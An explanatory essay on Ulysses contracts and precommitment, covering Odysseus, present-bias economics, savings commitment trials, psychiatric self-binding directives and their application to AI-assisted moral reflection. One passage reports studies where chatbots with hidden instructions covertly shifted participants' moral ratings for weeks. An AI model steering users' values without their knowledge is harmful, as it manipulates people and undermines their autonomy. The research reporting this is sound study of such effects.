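# Ulysses contracts and self-binding as models for committing in advance to AI-assisted moral reflection

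## What is a Ulysses contract, and what would it bind in moral reflection?

In a Ulysses contract, a person authorises others to enforce a decision and to disregard a later attempt to cancel it. The name comes from the Greek hero Odysseus, Ulysses in Latin, who had his crew tie him to the mast. Its best-known modern use is in psychiatry, where some people with recurring illness consent, while well, to treatment they expect to refuse when ill.

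People could also use Ulysses contracts for moral reflection with the help of AI. Someone who asks an AI system to help her work out what she ought to value may want to commit in advance to the result, but worry that she will back out. Whether others could rightly hold her to that commitment depends partly on exactly what she has asked them to enforce.

### The ship and the Sirens

In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Odysseus that his ship will pass the Sirens, singers whose listeners never get home. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the men must tie him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they must add more ropes. Odysseus explains all this to the crew. When he hears the song, he wants to get free and signals to them with his brows. They keep rowing, and two of them pull the ropes tighter.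 Once the ship is out of earshot, they take out the wax and untie him.

Odysseus foresees that the Sirens' song will threaten his judgment, so he orders his crew to bind him and to ignore any orders he gives while he hears it. The ropes would be little use without the second order, because a crew would normally untie their captain if he told them to.

The Sirens tell Odysseus that they know everything that happens on earth, and that a man who listens "goes his way a wiser man". So his wish to stay could feel to him like a wish to learn rather than a lapse.

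In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a November 2025 lecture, Pelc describes asking graduate students in international relations how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Both orders come from the same man, and the crew would ordinarily follow the more recent one, which he gives from the mast. But Homer's crew have strong evidence for keeping him tied. The warning came from a goddess, the song starts and stops at definite points on the voyage, and Ulysses has told them beforehand what he will ask for and why they should refuse. With less evidence, the crew might be jailers. The University of Oxford's announcement of the talk, *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, included the question of when self-imposed constraints bring greater freedom and when they turn into domination.

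### Two times, two instructions

In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) defines a Ulysses contract as an agreement that person A makes with person B at time t1 about what B will do at a later time, t2. B agrees to make A abide by her earlier intentions and to ignore any attempt by A to withdraw the authorisation. The second commitment is contentious because it requires B to disregard A's refusal at t2. The central puzzle about such contracts is why A's will at t2 should lack the authority it had at t1, and philosophers have given rival answers.

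A Ulysses contract is a form of precommitment, which is any step a person takes now to remove, penalise or make harder an option she expects to choose later. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* lists smoking, procrastinating and diving off a high board among the acts on which people's preferences at the moment of decision can differ from their earlier ones. A smoker can precommit by throwing away her cigarettes without anyone having to overrule her, but a Ulysses contract needs other people to keep enforcing it while the person it binds objects.

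It also differs from three more familiar arrangements.

A promise to another person gives that person a claim. If Ann agrees to sell Ben her house and then regrets it, Ben may hold her to the sale or let her off. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) observes that contract law generally enforces commitments that the promisor has come to regret. But much of the case for enforcing Ann's promise is what Ben would lose if she backed out. The enforcer of a Ulysses contract may have nothing to lose, so the justification for overriding the signer has to come mainly from the signer herself.

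A patient uses an ordinary advance directive to tell doctors what she wants in case she becomes unable to decide, usually because she is unconscious or cannot communicate. A Ulysses contract is meant to be followed even when she can speak and objects to it.

Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that duties to oneself can give a person real reason to comply, but that the person's present self can always waive them. If that is right, a private resolution, which involves nobody else, gives weak protection against a change of mind, because the person who wants to be released can also grant the release. Handing enforcement to somebody else is meant to prevent this.

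### What the AI might do

In AI-assisted moral reflection, people use AI systems to examine, extend or revise their moral views. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposed an early and influential version, an "artificial moral advisor" that would judge dispassionately and consistently while taking account of the user's own principles and values.

O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, imagine Flora, who is in a restaurant and no longer knows what to order after an argument about animals and the climate. An AI assistant could tell her how much farmed chickens suffer or which dish took the most resources to produce. It could look for patterns in her past judgments and point out where her values conflict with one another or with her actions. It could argue for and against eating meat, and play devil's advocate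 against whichever side she preferred. It might also warn her that she is too tired or stressed to decide well.

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, place existing proposals on a spectrum according to how much of the judging the AI does. At one end the AI decides what is right in the person's place, and at the other it supports her own deliberation and she decides. They prefer the supporting role but warn that an assistant that only helps people apply principles they already hold may become an echo chamber. If a person's principles are bad, a useful assistant has to be able to make her question them.

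Gloor goes much further in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, with a thought experiment about reflection under nearly ideal conditions. A person has unlimited time, a comfortable place to think and a superintelligent adviser that is as neutral about values as an adviser can be. She can run simulated copies of herself, for instance to find out what she would believe if she had read the same philosophers in a different order, and she may let one of these copies choose her values for her. At the end, she or the copy gives the adviser a precise specification of those values. Nothing this elaborate exists, but it is easier to imagine a more modest version of the simulation, in which an AI that knows a person's views well predicts where a long reflection would take her. She would then learn the probable conclusion before doing the thinking.

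Values may change during reflection for good reasons. Flora may learn how factory farms treat animals and decide that she had been giving their welfare too little weight. Other changes depend more on how the process happens to run. Gloor points out that the order in which someone encounters new considerations can affect her conclusions, and that even an adviser designed to be neutral must choose how to phrase them. Some possible changes, such as artificially enhanced reasoning, are so drastic that Flora might doubt beforehand whether to trust the person she would become.

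Experiments have begun to measure the less dramatic kind of change. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Most first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The model's prompt named no values and told it not to recommend anything. The other participants read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. On a values questionnaire immediately afterwards, those who had talked to a model put 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. By the next task, which everyone did without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

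Chatbots instructed to persuade had longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss morally dubious acts with a chatbot whose hidden task was to move their ratings. Ratings of acts that participants had judged harshly fell from about 7.5 to 6.8 on a nine-point scale of immorality, measured two weeks later, while ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that the steering went unnoticed, though this is only indirect evidence. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 124 people, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. Each moved its users towards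 its own way of thinking, and the shift lasted at least two weeks.

These encounters were short, and the two lasting effects came from systems that researchers had built to push in a chosen direction, so the results don't show what a year with a careful adviser would do. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a person would end such a year with the same values she had at the start.

### Committing to a process, an outcome or a limit

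A person who wants to bind herself before reflecting could commit to quite different things. Suppose Flora decides to spend a month working through the ethics of food with an AI.

She might make a *procedure commitment* by promising a friend that she will finish the month and hear out the arguments she dislikes, while leaving open what she will eat afterwards. She could instead make a *verdict commitment* by promising to adopt whatever diet the reflection recommends. A *protective commitment* would keep a stated value or limit in force regardless of what the reflection recommends. For example, she might promise that she will still eat the chicken her grandmother cooks for her.

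Flora can combine these commitments, and each becomes a Ulysses contract once she authorises her friend to enforce it even if she later tries to call it off. The procedure commitment might then require her to sit through some unwelcome conversations, while the verdict commitment might require her to live by a moral view she had never heard of when she made it.

Odysseus's own contract is protective. He will hear everything the Sirens have to say, and the ship will sail for home regardless.

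### Mara's fund

An invented case shows why the verdict commitment is harder. Mara has a fund of 100 million dollars to give away. She expects to spend it on children's hospitals, but she suspects that her moral views owe too much to her upbringing. So she signs an agreement with a board of trustees. She will reflect for a year with the help of an AI adviser, and the trustees will then send the money wherever the reflection points, even if she later objects. She wants that last clause because she might reject a strange conclusion out of habit or to avoid appalling her family.

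Odysseus's ropes stop him from acting on what he hears, whereas Mara's contract would make her act on what her adviser tells her. Mara thinks the danger is that she will be too timid to pay when the time comes. A sceptical trustee might think the danger is the adviser, and that the contract commits her to following the influence she should be protected from.

There are three moments at which the trustees might ask what Mara wants.

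The first is the signing, when Mara is calm and has thought about the risks of backing out. She agrees without knowing what the reflection will conclude, because nobody can tell her yet.

Next, suppose she sees the conclusion while her values are unchanged. This could happen early, if the adviser can predict after a few weeks where the year would lead. The adviser reports that all the money should go to improving the lives of farmed fish and none to hospitals. Mara is horrified. She is now an *unchanged judge*, someone who assesses the conclusion by the values she held when she signed, but who now knows what the conclusion is. Her refusal could be the flinch she warned the trustees about, or it could mean that she has spotted a mistake. The two may look much the same from the outside.

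After the full year, Mara's values may have changed. She would then be a *changed judge*, who cares about fish in a way that would once have puzzled her. If she is glad to pay, the trustees have nobody to override, although her approval now rests on values that the reflection helped to produce. But she may still object, either because her views have kept changing and she now rejects the conclusion about fish as well, or because she has come to believe that nobody should sign away a moral decision. The trustees would then be enforcing a commitment she made under values she no longer holds.

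Odysseus's crew had an easier task, because they could row until the song stopped and then untie him. Mara's change may be permanent, so she may never regain her old values and be able to thank or blame the trustees. She also need not be ill or confused, and may well have full decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Law and medicine usually require this capacity before others must respect a refusal.

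A real year might not divide so neatly, since values can shift gradually while the conclusion is still forming. The trustees would still have to decide whom to obey. Does Mara's signature bind all her later selves? If she reads the conclusion with her old values intact and says no, should the trustees listen? Once her values have changed, how much should her objection or approval count?

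## When is it rational to limit one's own later choices?

Mara wants her trustees to take a choice away from her. This is odd if she is rational, because people can usually ignore an extra option. Economists studying this puzzle from the 1950s onwards pointed out that people can't always count on themselves to do so. Someone who can predict that she will choose differently later may do better, as she sees things now, by removing the option.

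### Why plans reverse

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock to live on and plans how to spread it over the coming years. He asked whether she would keep to the plan if she could reconsider it later and her tastes and means had turned out exactly as she expected.

Strotz showed that a person can be sure of keeping to a plan only if she discounts the future at a constant rate. If each year of delay takes 10 per cent off the value of a reward, 1958 counts for 10 per cent less than 1957 whether she is deciding in 1956 or in 1957, so when 1957 arrives she will confirm her plan. With any other pattern of discounting, the relative weight of the two years shifts as they get closer. Strotz suspected that most people start life giving extra weight to immediate rewards, and that parents and social pressure teach them to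 plan more evenly.

Economists now call this tendency *present bias* and usually describe it with two numbers, beta and delta. At time t, a person values what lies ahead as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here u is her satisfaction in each period, and delta (δ) is the ordinary discount factor for each further period of delay. Beta (β) is a second discount factor, applied once to everything that isn't happening now. If β is 1, she discounts at a constant rate and sticks to her plans, but if it is less than 1, she has present bias.

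Suppose Nora has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, so she values any future reward at half its immediate value, however long the delay. She can have a reward of 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after.

| When Nora does the valuing | 10 tomorrow | 15 the day after |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |
| Tomorrow | 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |

Today she would rather wait for the 15. Tomorrow she will take the 10, because it will have arrived and regained its full value while the 15 is still a day away. If she can lock the 10 away today, she will get the 15 instead. She values that gain at 2.5 today, so she should be willing to give up anything less than 2.5 today to secure it.

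If no lock is available, Strotz thought she should choose the best plan she will actually follow, which here means counting on the 10. He called this consistent planning. But he thought people often do find locks. They join Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes that pay poor interest, and he had his own salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, since people who don't know what they will want, or what chances they will have, will also give something up to keep their options open.

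### Seeing the reversal coming

Nora will pay for a lock only if she expects to need one. Economists call a person *naive* if she has present bias but believes she won't have it in the future, and *sophisticated* if she knows she will.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) adapts an example about someone with a report to write. It inflates present costs instead of halving later ones, which is equivalent. Suppose present costs feel twice as large as they are, and writing the report costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, a naive writer compares a cost that feels like 2 with a cost of 1.5 on Friday, so she puts the report off. On Friday, the cost of 1.5 feels like 3, which is more than Saturday's 2.25, so she puts it off again. A sophisticated writer can see on Thursday that she would delay again on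 Friday. She therefore compares a cost that feels like 2 now with a cost of 2.25 on Saturday, and starts writing.

Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. If the report were due on Friday, the sophisticated writer would also wait a day and spend 1.5 units of effort on work that could have taken 1. Still, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in tasks of this kind a sophisticated planner never spends more than the minimum possible effort multiplied by the bias factor, which is two here. A naive planner's losses can grow exponentially with the size of the task, and planners who underestimate their bias can do as badly as naive ones.

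### What people bind themselves against, and how

The philosopher Jon Elster has written the fullest treatment of self-commitment. Verbeek (2007) reports in *Rational Self-Commitment* that Elster counts removing an option as committing oneself only if it is easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing later with the option still available. Flushing cigarettes down the toilet, for example, qualifies if it is easier than sitting next to them all evening without smoking.

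Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which has the same title as Pelc's essay, separates the reasons people have for binding themselves from the devices they use. One reason is passion. A man who knows he says terrible things when he is angry may decide to stay away from his brother's wedding. Another is time inconsistency, which is Nora's trouble and needs no strong feeling at all. A person may also expect her preferences to change while she remains perfectly clear-headed. Some states belong on both lists, since people take precautions against their own anger but also work themselves into a rage to get their way. (Elster had once treated constitutions as a form of self-binding too, but came to think that politicians mostly want to bind other people.)

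Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) collects many self-binding devices, from trivial to drastic. Some people remove the option by keeping no alcohol in the house or having their jaws wired shut. Others attach a penalty to it, by betting a friend that they won't smoke or taking a drug that makes them sick if they drink. Delay helps against impulses that pass quickly, which is one reason for a compulsory wait before a contract takes effect. People can also avoid their triggers. In *On Anger*, Seneca describes how Julius Caesar found letters that Romans had written to his rival Pompey and burned them to avoid becoming angry. Others recruit a helper, like the child who asks a friend to pull the string tied to a loose tooth.

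### Could she simply decide?

If Nora pays 1 for her lock, she gets the 15 but ends up worse off than somebody who just waited. The philosopher Edward McClennen made a version of this complaint in *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A sophisticated chooser will sometimes pay an outsider to manage her affairs, even though she could do better, however things turned out, by managing them herself for free. McClennen's alternative is *resolute choice*, in which a rational person adopts a plan and carries it out even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. Andreou argues in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that if this is possible, paying for a device may be needlessly roundabout, since a firm decision would achieve the same result and people would need devices only to make up for an irrational lack of resolve.

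But Nora's decision does not change what the rewards will be worth to her tomorrow, when the 10 will be worth 10 and the 15 will be worth 7.5. If what she has reason to do depends only on how the options compare at the time, her earlier decision gives her no new reason to wait. Elster's doubt was more basic, because he took a preference to be whatever a person would choose if offered the choice. On that view, nobody can choose against her own current preference, so only a change in her options could stop Nora from taking the 10.

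Verbeek defends deciding in advance with the example of a modern Ulysses, an office worker who has to walk past a bar called the Sirens on his way home to Penelope. He wants a hot dinner and an early night, but he knows that once his friends call out to him he will want a beer more, so he decides in advance to wave and keep walking. Verbeek argues that some reasons for settling a question early don't depend on how the options look later. Deciding early lets people think without being rushed and guard against last-minute mistakes. Ulysses has reason to suspect that his judgment will be worse outside the bar, so it is rational for him to decide now and treat the matter as closed.

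This seems right, and it explains why a person who reopens every plan at the last moment is making a mistake. But it gives Ulysses a reason to stick to his plan without guaranteeing that he will. On Verbeek's account, a plan should also resist reconsideration only as long as nothing new turns up, and new information may be a good reason to think again. This limits how well the account applies to Mara, whose year of reflection is supposed to produce new information.

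### What happened when people could sign up

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports a field trial of voluntary commitment with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Marketers helped everyone plan how to save for a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs, and offered them a free ordinary savings account. They then offered a random half of the participants a stricter account that required fixed deposits every week or two. Holders of this account chose their own penalty for failing, which would go to charity. According to John's earlier blog post on the trial, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty if a holder fell three deposits behind.

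Of those offered the account, 27 per cent accepted. By the date each person had set for reaching their goal, about four months later on average, people offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos more in the bank than the control group, or roughly three days' wages. The control group had saved an average of 27 pesos. But 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted, more than half of them straight after opening the account, and they lost between 150 and 300 pesos each.

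This could happen to Nora. A penalty will make her wait only if it is bigger than 2.5, the difference between 10 and 7.5. Suppose she knows that she has present bias but thinks her β is 0.6. She then expects to value the 15 at 9 tomorrow, so she thinks any penalty above 1 will be enough and picks 1.5. Tomorrow she takes the 10 and pays the penalty, because the 8.5 she has left is still more than the 7.5 at which she values waiting. Without the contract, she would have kept the whole 10.

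John thinks something like this may explain many of the defaults. Most clients either stopped depositing immediately or finished the plan, whereas random bad luck would be expected to cause defaults throughout it. Clients who scored higher on a measure of awareness of their own bias were less likely to sign up, chose bigger penalties when they did, and were less likely to default. This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because John had to infer clients' self-knowledge from survey answers.

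Other trials also improved average outcomes even though many participants failed. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2005) tested an account, also in the Philippines, that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings target they had chosen. According to John's summary, 28 per cent took it up and average savings rose by 81 per cent, but half of the clients made no deposit after the first. Of 62 who had chosen a target amount, six reached it within a year. Giné and colleagues offered Filipino smokers an account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted. The offer raised the share who quit by three percentage points, but two-thirds of those who signed up failed the test and lost their savings.

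Commitment contracts can work. When Kaur and colleagues let data-entry workers choose contracts that cut their pay on days when they missed a target, workers chose such contracts 36 per cent of the time and then hit the target 97 per cent of the time. John points out that the stakes were large and that the workers had set themselves modest goals. They could also adjust from one day to the next, unlike someone who signs a single contract for a whole year.

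### Which self should others help?

In all these trials, the researchers sided with the participant's earlier self, who had signed up. Schelling thought siding with the earlier self is usually right but surprisingly hard to justify.

He compares two hotel guests who both expect to want to watch the late film. One asks for a room with a television. The other, for that very reason, asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Both predict their later preference correctly. Most of the time people are like the first guest and plan to satisfy their future wishes, as when somebody books a ski trip in July. Self-binding is for people who, like the second guest, reject in advance what they will later want.

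Schelling's hardest example comes from an old film of *Moby-Dick*. The whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab knows why they are doing this and what will happen if they don't, but he begs them to stop. They do it anyway, and afterwards he bears them no grudge.

Schelling first thought this was an easy case because Ahab would thank the sailors later, but he came to doubt what the thanks would prove. The Ahab who thanks them is no longer the one in agony. A comfortable lecturer isn't a neutral judge either of whether an hour of agony is worth the years that follow. Schelling noticed the same bias in his confidence that people should get up when the alarm goes off: "I write only when I am awake". He concluded that he was taking sides when he favored the Ahab who survives, because he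 could no more weigh that Ahab against the one being burned than he could weigh the interests of two different people.

Sometimes it isn't clear which of a person's conflicting wishes to follow. Schelling describes a patient who begs every night to die and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. Perhaps the night distorts the patient's judgment, or perhaps by midday the patient has forgotten how bad the pain was. Schelling suggests that looking for the one authentic self may be a mistake, since both could be authentic. The people at the bedside would then have to decide what is fair to two selves who can hardly bargain with each other, because they are never present at the same time.

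Strotz had run into the same difficulty. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, and he concluded that it makes no sense to ask what "the consumer" wants when the consumer keeps changing. But he did suggest, as a rule of thumb, that people are probably good judges of how to divide things between two dates when neither is close, so society should let them bind themselves if the binding starts a couple of years from now. Nora fits this rule, since today she discounts both rewards equally and prefers the larger one. Mara's agreement fits it fairly well too, because no money moves for a year.

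When Schelling was writing, American law mostly put a person's current wishes ahead of her earlier ones. A client could agree that a weight-loss clinic would get no fee unless it kept her there, but the clinic could not hold her once she asked to leave, and she could not sue it afterwards for letting her go. A vow, as a promise to oneself, had no legal force. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law and imagined ways to fill it. People might put themselves on a register of those whom no bar may serve, or sign contracts from which they could not release the other party. If a client screamed to get out, an inspector would check whether she had any reason beyond wanting cigarettes.

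He then listed what could go wrong. The worse self might be the one that makes the commitment, as if Mr Hyde were to bind Dr Jekyll. A smoker who has sworn off cigarettes might learn that she is dying anyway and want one. He thought the strongest objection was that employers, judges and spouses would start to demand vows that were voluntary only in name. He recommended cautious experiments and guessed that a sensible legal approach might take generations to develop.

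### What has to stay the same

When Nora buys her lock, she knows what will tempt her, when, and what it will tempt her to do. Odysseus knew the same about the Sirens. The Philippine savers knew most of this, but many still seem to have misjudged how strong the temptation would be.

Today's Nora and tomorrow's Nora also agree that 15 is more than 10. They disagree only about how much it matters that a reward is available now, so it makes sense to say that the lock leaves her better off. John relies on the same agreement when measuring welfare by adding up what a person consumes in each period, without favouring either. Strotz's model assumes it too. The weight a person gives to a future date changes as the date approaches, but the satisfaction she would get on that date does not depend on when she thinks about it. Strotz warned that if the passing of time altered more than the weights, the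 problem would become "more involved".

Verbeek gives the example of Mark, who is 11 and finds girls disgusting. Mark has noticed that slightly older boys act irrationally over girls, and he expects to do the same. Verbeek thinks Mark should not bind himself now to a life without girls, because he has no reason to distrust his future judgment. What is good for a boy of 16 may really differ from what is good for a boy of 11.

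Mara's case is harder to interpret. Suppose she rates the grant to children's hospitals at 15 and the grant for farmed fish at 10 when she signs, but would reverse those ratings after a year with the adviser. If the trustees send the money to the fish, the outcome is 5 worse by her first ratings and 5 better by her second. Beta and delta don't determine which ratings to use, because they only adjust for when a reward arrives.

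## How do psychiatric self-binding directives work in practice?

Nora's preferences reverse because a reward comes closer, but in bipolar disorder, illness can reverse a person's preferences, and recovery usually restores them. People with the disorder have episodes of mania and depression, often with long healthy periods in between. During mania they have relentless energy, sleep little and lose their inhibitions, and many don't believe they are ill. While well, some write a *self-binding directive*, a psychiatric advance directive in which they consent to future compulsory care. They cannot revoke it during the episode it covers.

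### Why compulsory treatment comes too late

Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe a 48-year-old former electrician, P, who had been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode, people stripped his flat of everything he owned, including the bed, and took his car. His family could see episodes coming and warned his doctors. But in the early stages P refused treatment and seemed to be in control, so he didn't qualify for compulsory treatment until he was much worse. For three years he had been asking doctors to detain him as soon as the next episode began, although he hated being detained.

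The delay follows from the legal tests, which typically require a risk of harm. According to Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, a Dutch judge must find that the person has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm to her or others, and that compulsory care is a proportionate last resort. Someone who stays up all night planning a new business probably won't meet that test. By the time she does, she may have spent her savings or lost her job. A Dutch patient told van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, that without a directive the clinic would have had to wait for danger, adding, "I just don't reach that level".

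High thresholds for involuntary treatment protect people who are merely excitable. A directive lets a person set a lower threshold for herself, based on what happened in her earlier episodes.

### Writing a directive

The first published case report of a directive in use concerns an Englishwoman called Jessica in *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026). She was a widow in her fifties with two dependent children and had lived with bipolar disorder for decades. She had been in hospital four times, once involuntarily. She was about to start a new job and worried that she would lose it if she had another episode. A project in South East London offered to help her write a crisis plan with a self-binding clause.

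Jessica wrote a first draft of her directive with an independent facilitator, then met her psychiatrist and a relative to go through it. She seemed low at the meeting. She could still make decisions about her treatment, but she had trouble imagining that she would recover, or that a crisis could unfold in more than one way. The group postponed the meeting until she was better, because they wanted her to be able to picture the future she was planning for as well as have basic decision-making capacity.

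Next, she listed the signs that she was becoming manic: spending a lot of money, hardly sleeping, having too much energy and inviting "random people" into her life. P's list included fast speech, irritability and grandiosity, but also "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Both lists came from experience, but Mara can't give her trustees a list like this because she has never spent a year reflecting with an AI adviser.

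The signs are hard to choose because they must appear early enough for the directive to serve its purpose, and early signs can look like ordinary behaviour. Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive that allowed six weeks of compulsory care if a woman showed at least two of eight signs. These included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, neglecting herself, and a "basic rejecting attitude". Someone who was feeling generous and in a bad mood might meet that test without being ill.

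A directive also states which treatments the person wants. Jessica preferred a higher dose of quetiapine, the antipsychotic she already took, and a sedative. She advised against olanzapine, another antipsychotic, because it made her gain weight and she knew she would stop taking it when manic. She refused electroconvulsive therapy outright. Her psychiatrist agreed to the drug choices and specified the doses. Reviewing requests in this way can prevent later disappointment. One of the Dutch patients had asked for biperiden to treat psychosis and was bitter that nobody gave it to him, but doctors normally use it for the side effects of antipsychotics.

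Someone then has to decide when the directive applies. In the model that Gergel and Owen propose, the listed signs do not lead straight to compulsory treatment:

1. When the signs appear, the clinical team offers the treatment named in the directive.
2. If the person refuses, clinicians immediately assess whether she has the capacity to decide about treatment, using her own description of how she changes when she is ill.
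3. If she lacks capacity, they detain and treat her as the directive asks, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A court or tribunal oversees this in the usual way.

The second step keeps the directive from overriding a refusal made with capacity, though other writers would allow it to do so. The step also makes the timing harder to judge. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. But those people were already ill enough to be in hospital, whereas a directive is supposed to work earlier, and capacity usually fades gradually. Relatives and clinicians may also disagree about whether an episode has begun. When one Dutch patient's sister rang the clinic to warn of a relapse, the staff said they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the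 sister had been right.

The directive should also say how long compulsory care may last. Dutch law requires a maximum duration and conditions for stopping. Gergel and Owen would let the person suggest a duration and describe the signs of her recovery, but these would guide the clinicians and the court without binding them.

Finally, the person needs a way to change her mind while she is well. Under Gergel and Owen's model, she can revise or cancel the directive whenever she has capacity. A directive that nobody updates may bind her to wishes she gave up years ago, or name a crisis contact who has died. Jessica had to change her contacts after a bereavement.

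### What the law allows

Jurisdictions differ widely on whether a directive can authorise compulsory care and whether the person can cancel it while ill. The Australian entries in this table follow the description of the law in *Self-binding directives for mental health treatment* (Del Villar and Ryan, 2020).

| Jurisdiction | What the directive can do | Can the person cancel it while ill? |
|---|---|---|
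| Netherlands | Allow a judge to authorise compulsory care in circumstances the person has described | Only by repeating the steps for making it, including a capacity assessment |
| South Australia | Take effect when signs chosen by the person appear, though doctors may decline to follow it | Not if it rules out revocation, unless she shows a conscious wish to override that clause |
| Western Australia | Give consent that doctors should ordinarily follow | Yes, a change of mind cancels it even if she lacks capacity |
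| England and Wales | Inform decisions under ordinary mental health law | It has no binding force that she would need to cancel |
| Germany | Refuse treatment with binding force, but not lower the threshold for compulsory treatment | The law sets no formal requirements for revoking it |

The Netherlands has provided for self-binding directives since 2008 and replaced its original rules in 2020. In a three-country comparison also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) explain that anyone aged 16 or over can write one with the professional treating them, once an independent physician has found that they have capacity. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) adds that a second, independent psychiatrist must review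 the case and a judge must approve before anyone can treat the person against their will.

These checks protect people from wrongful detention, but they take time. Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation can take more than four weeks, while a manic episode can develop within days. Van Melle and colleagues recommend a ruling within 24 hours of a joint request from the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts. The Dutch government has consulted on a draft bill that would shorten the procedure and let compulsory care begin before the judge has ruled.

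Few Dutch patients are bound by a directive each year. *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024), a monitoring report on the Dutch law, counts 15,655 authorisations for compulsory care in 2023. An average of about three a month, or roughly one in 400, were based on a self-binding directive, up from two a month in 2022.

South Australia comes closest to letting people define in advance when they have lost capacity, because a directive there can name the symptoms that count. It can also state that it is not to be revoked, but the statute's exception for a conscious wish to revoke could weaken that clause considerably. A manic patient who shouts that she is cancelling the whole document, including the clause against cancelling it, might seem to be expressing such a wish. Doctors can also decline to follow a directive that they reasonably believe doesn't reflect her current wishes, so even an irrevocable directive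 does not guarantee treatment. Del Villar and Ryan also found it unclear whether South Australian doctors could use force to carry one out.

In Western Australia, a person can cancel her directive informally by changing her mind, even after losing capacity, so the rule favours the later self. If she writes a directive to override the objection she expects to make when ill, that objection will cancel it. The same sort of directive would survive her objection in Queensland or Victoria, where only someone with capacity can revoke one.

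German law gives much more force to an advance refusal of treatment than to an advance request for it. As Gloeckler and colleagues explain, a valid refusal binds doctors even while the patient is in hospital involuntarily, and even if following it is bad for her health. But P could not use a German directive to arrange compulsory treatment at the first signs of mania. If he objected at the time, doctors would have to meet the ordinary statutory conditions for treating him by force. Dutch law does nearly the opposite. It provides a special procedure for people who ask in advance for compulsory care, and it allows doctors to override an advance refusal of psychiatric treatment when the conditions for compulsory care are met.

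Stephenson and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the law in England and Wales does not support self-binding directives. Jessica's project worked around this by combining two statutes. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, she recorded a wish that professionals assess her for detention when certain signs appeared. The decision to detain her still fell under the Mental Health Act 1983, which requires two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, to agree. They could consider her document, but it did not oblige them to admit her. In 2018, an independent review of the Mental Health Act recommended statutory support for "advance choice documents", in which people record how they would like to be treated if detained.

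### What patients and professionals think

The largest survey suggests that many people with bipolar disorder like the idea of self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them. The charity Bipolar UK sent the questionnaire to its mailing list in late 2017. Of those who replied, 77 per cent thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against it.

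The researchers could analyse the reasons that 565 people gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking, and 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or staying safe. One supporter described being convinced during an episode that suicidal thoughts were "my true desires", and feeling grateful afterwards not to have acted on them.

Of the 65 opponents, 33 had practical worries, for example that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. Another 26 objections were that what a person thinks when ill is still valid, and the same number were that overruling it would be disrespectful or violate people's rights. One opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed mania, felt productive during it and did not want a psychiatrist to treat it as damage. The opponents had a diagnosis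 too, and a quarter had been detained at least once, so their objections can't be explained by ignorance of the illness.

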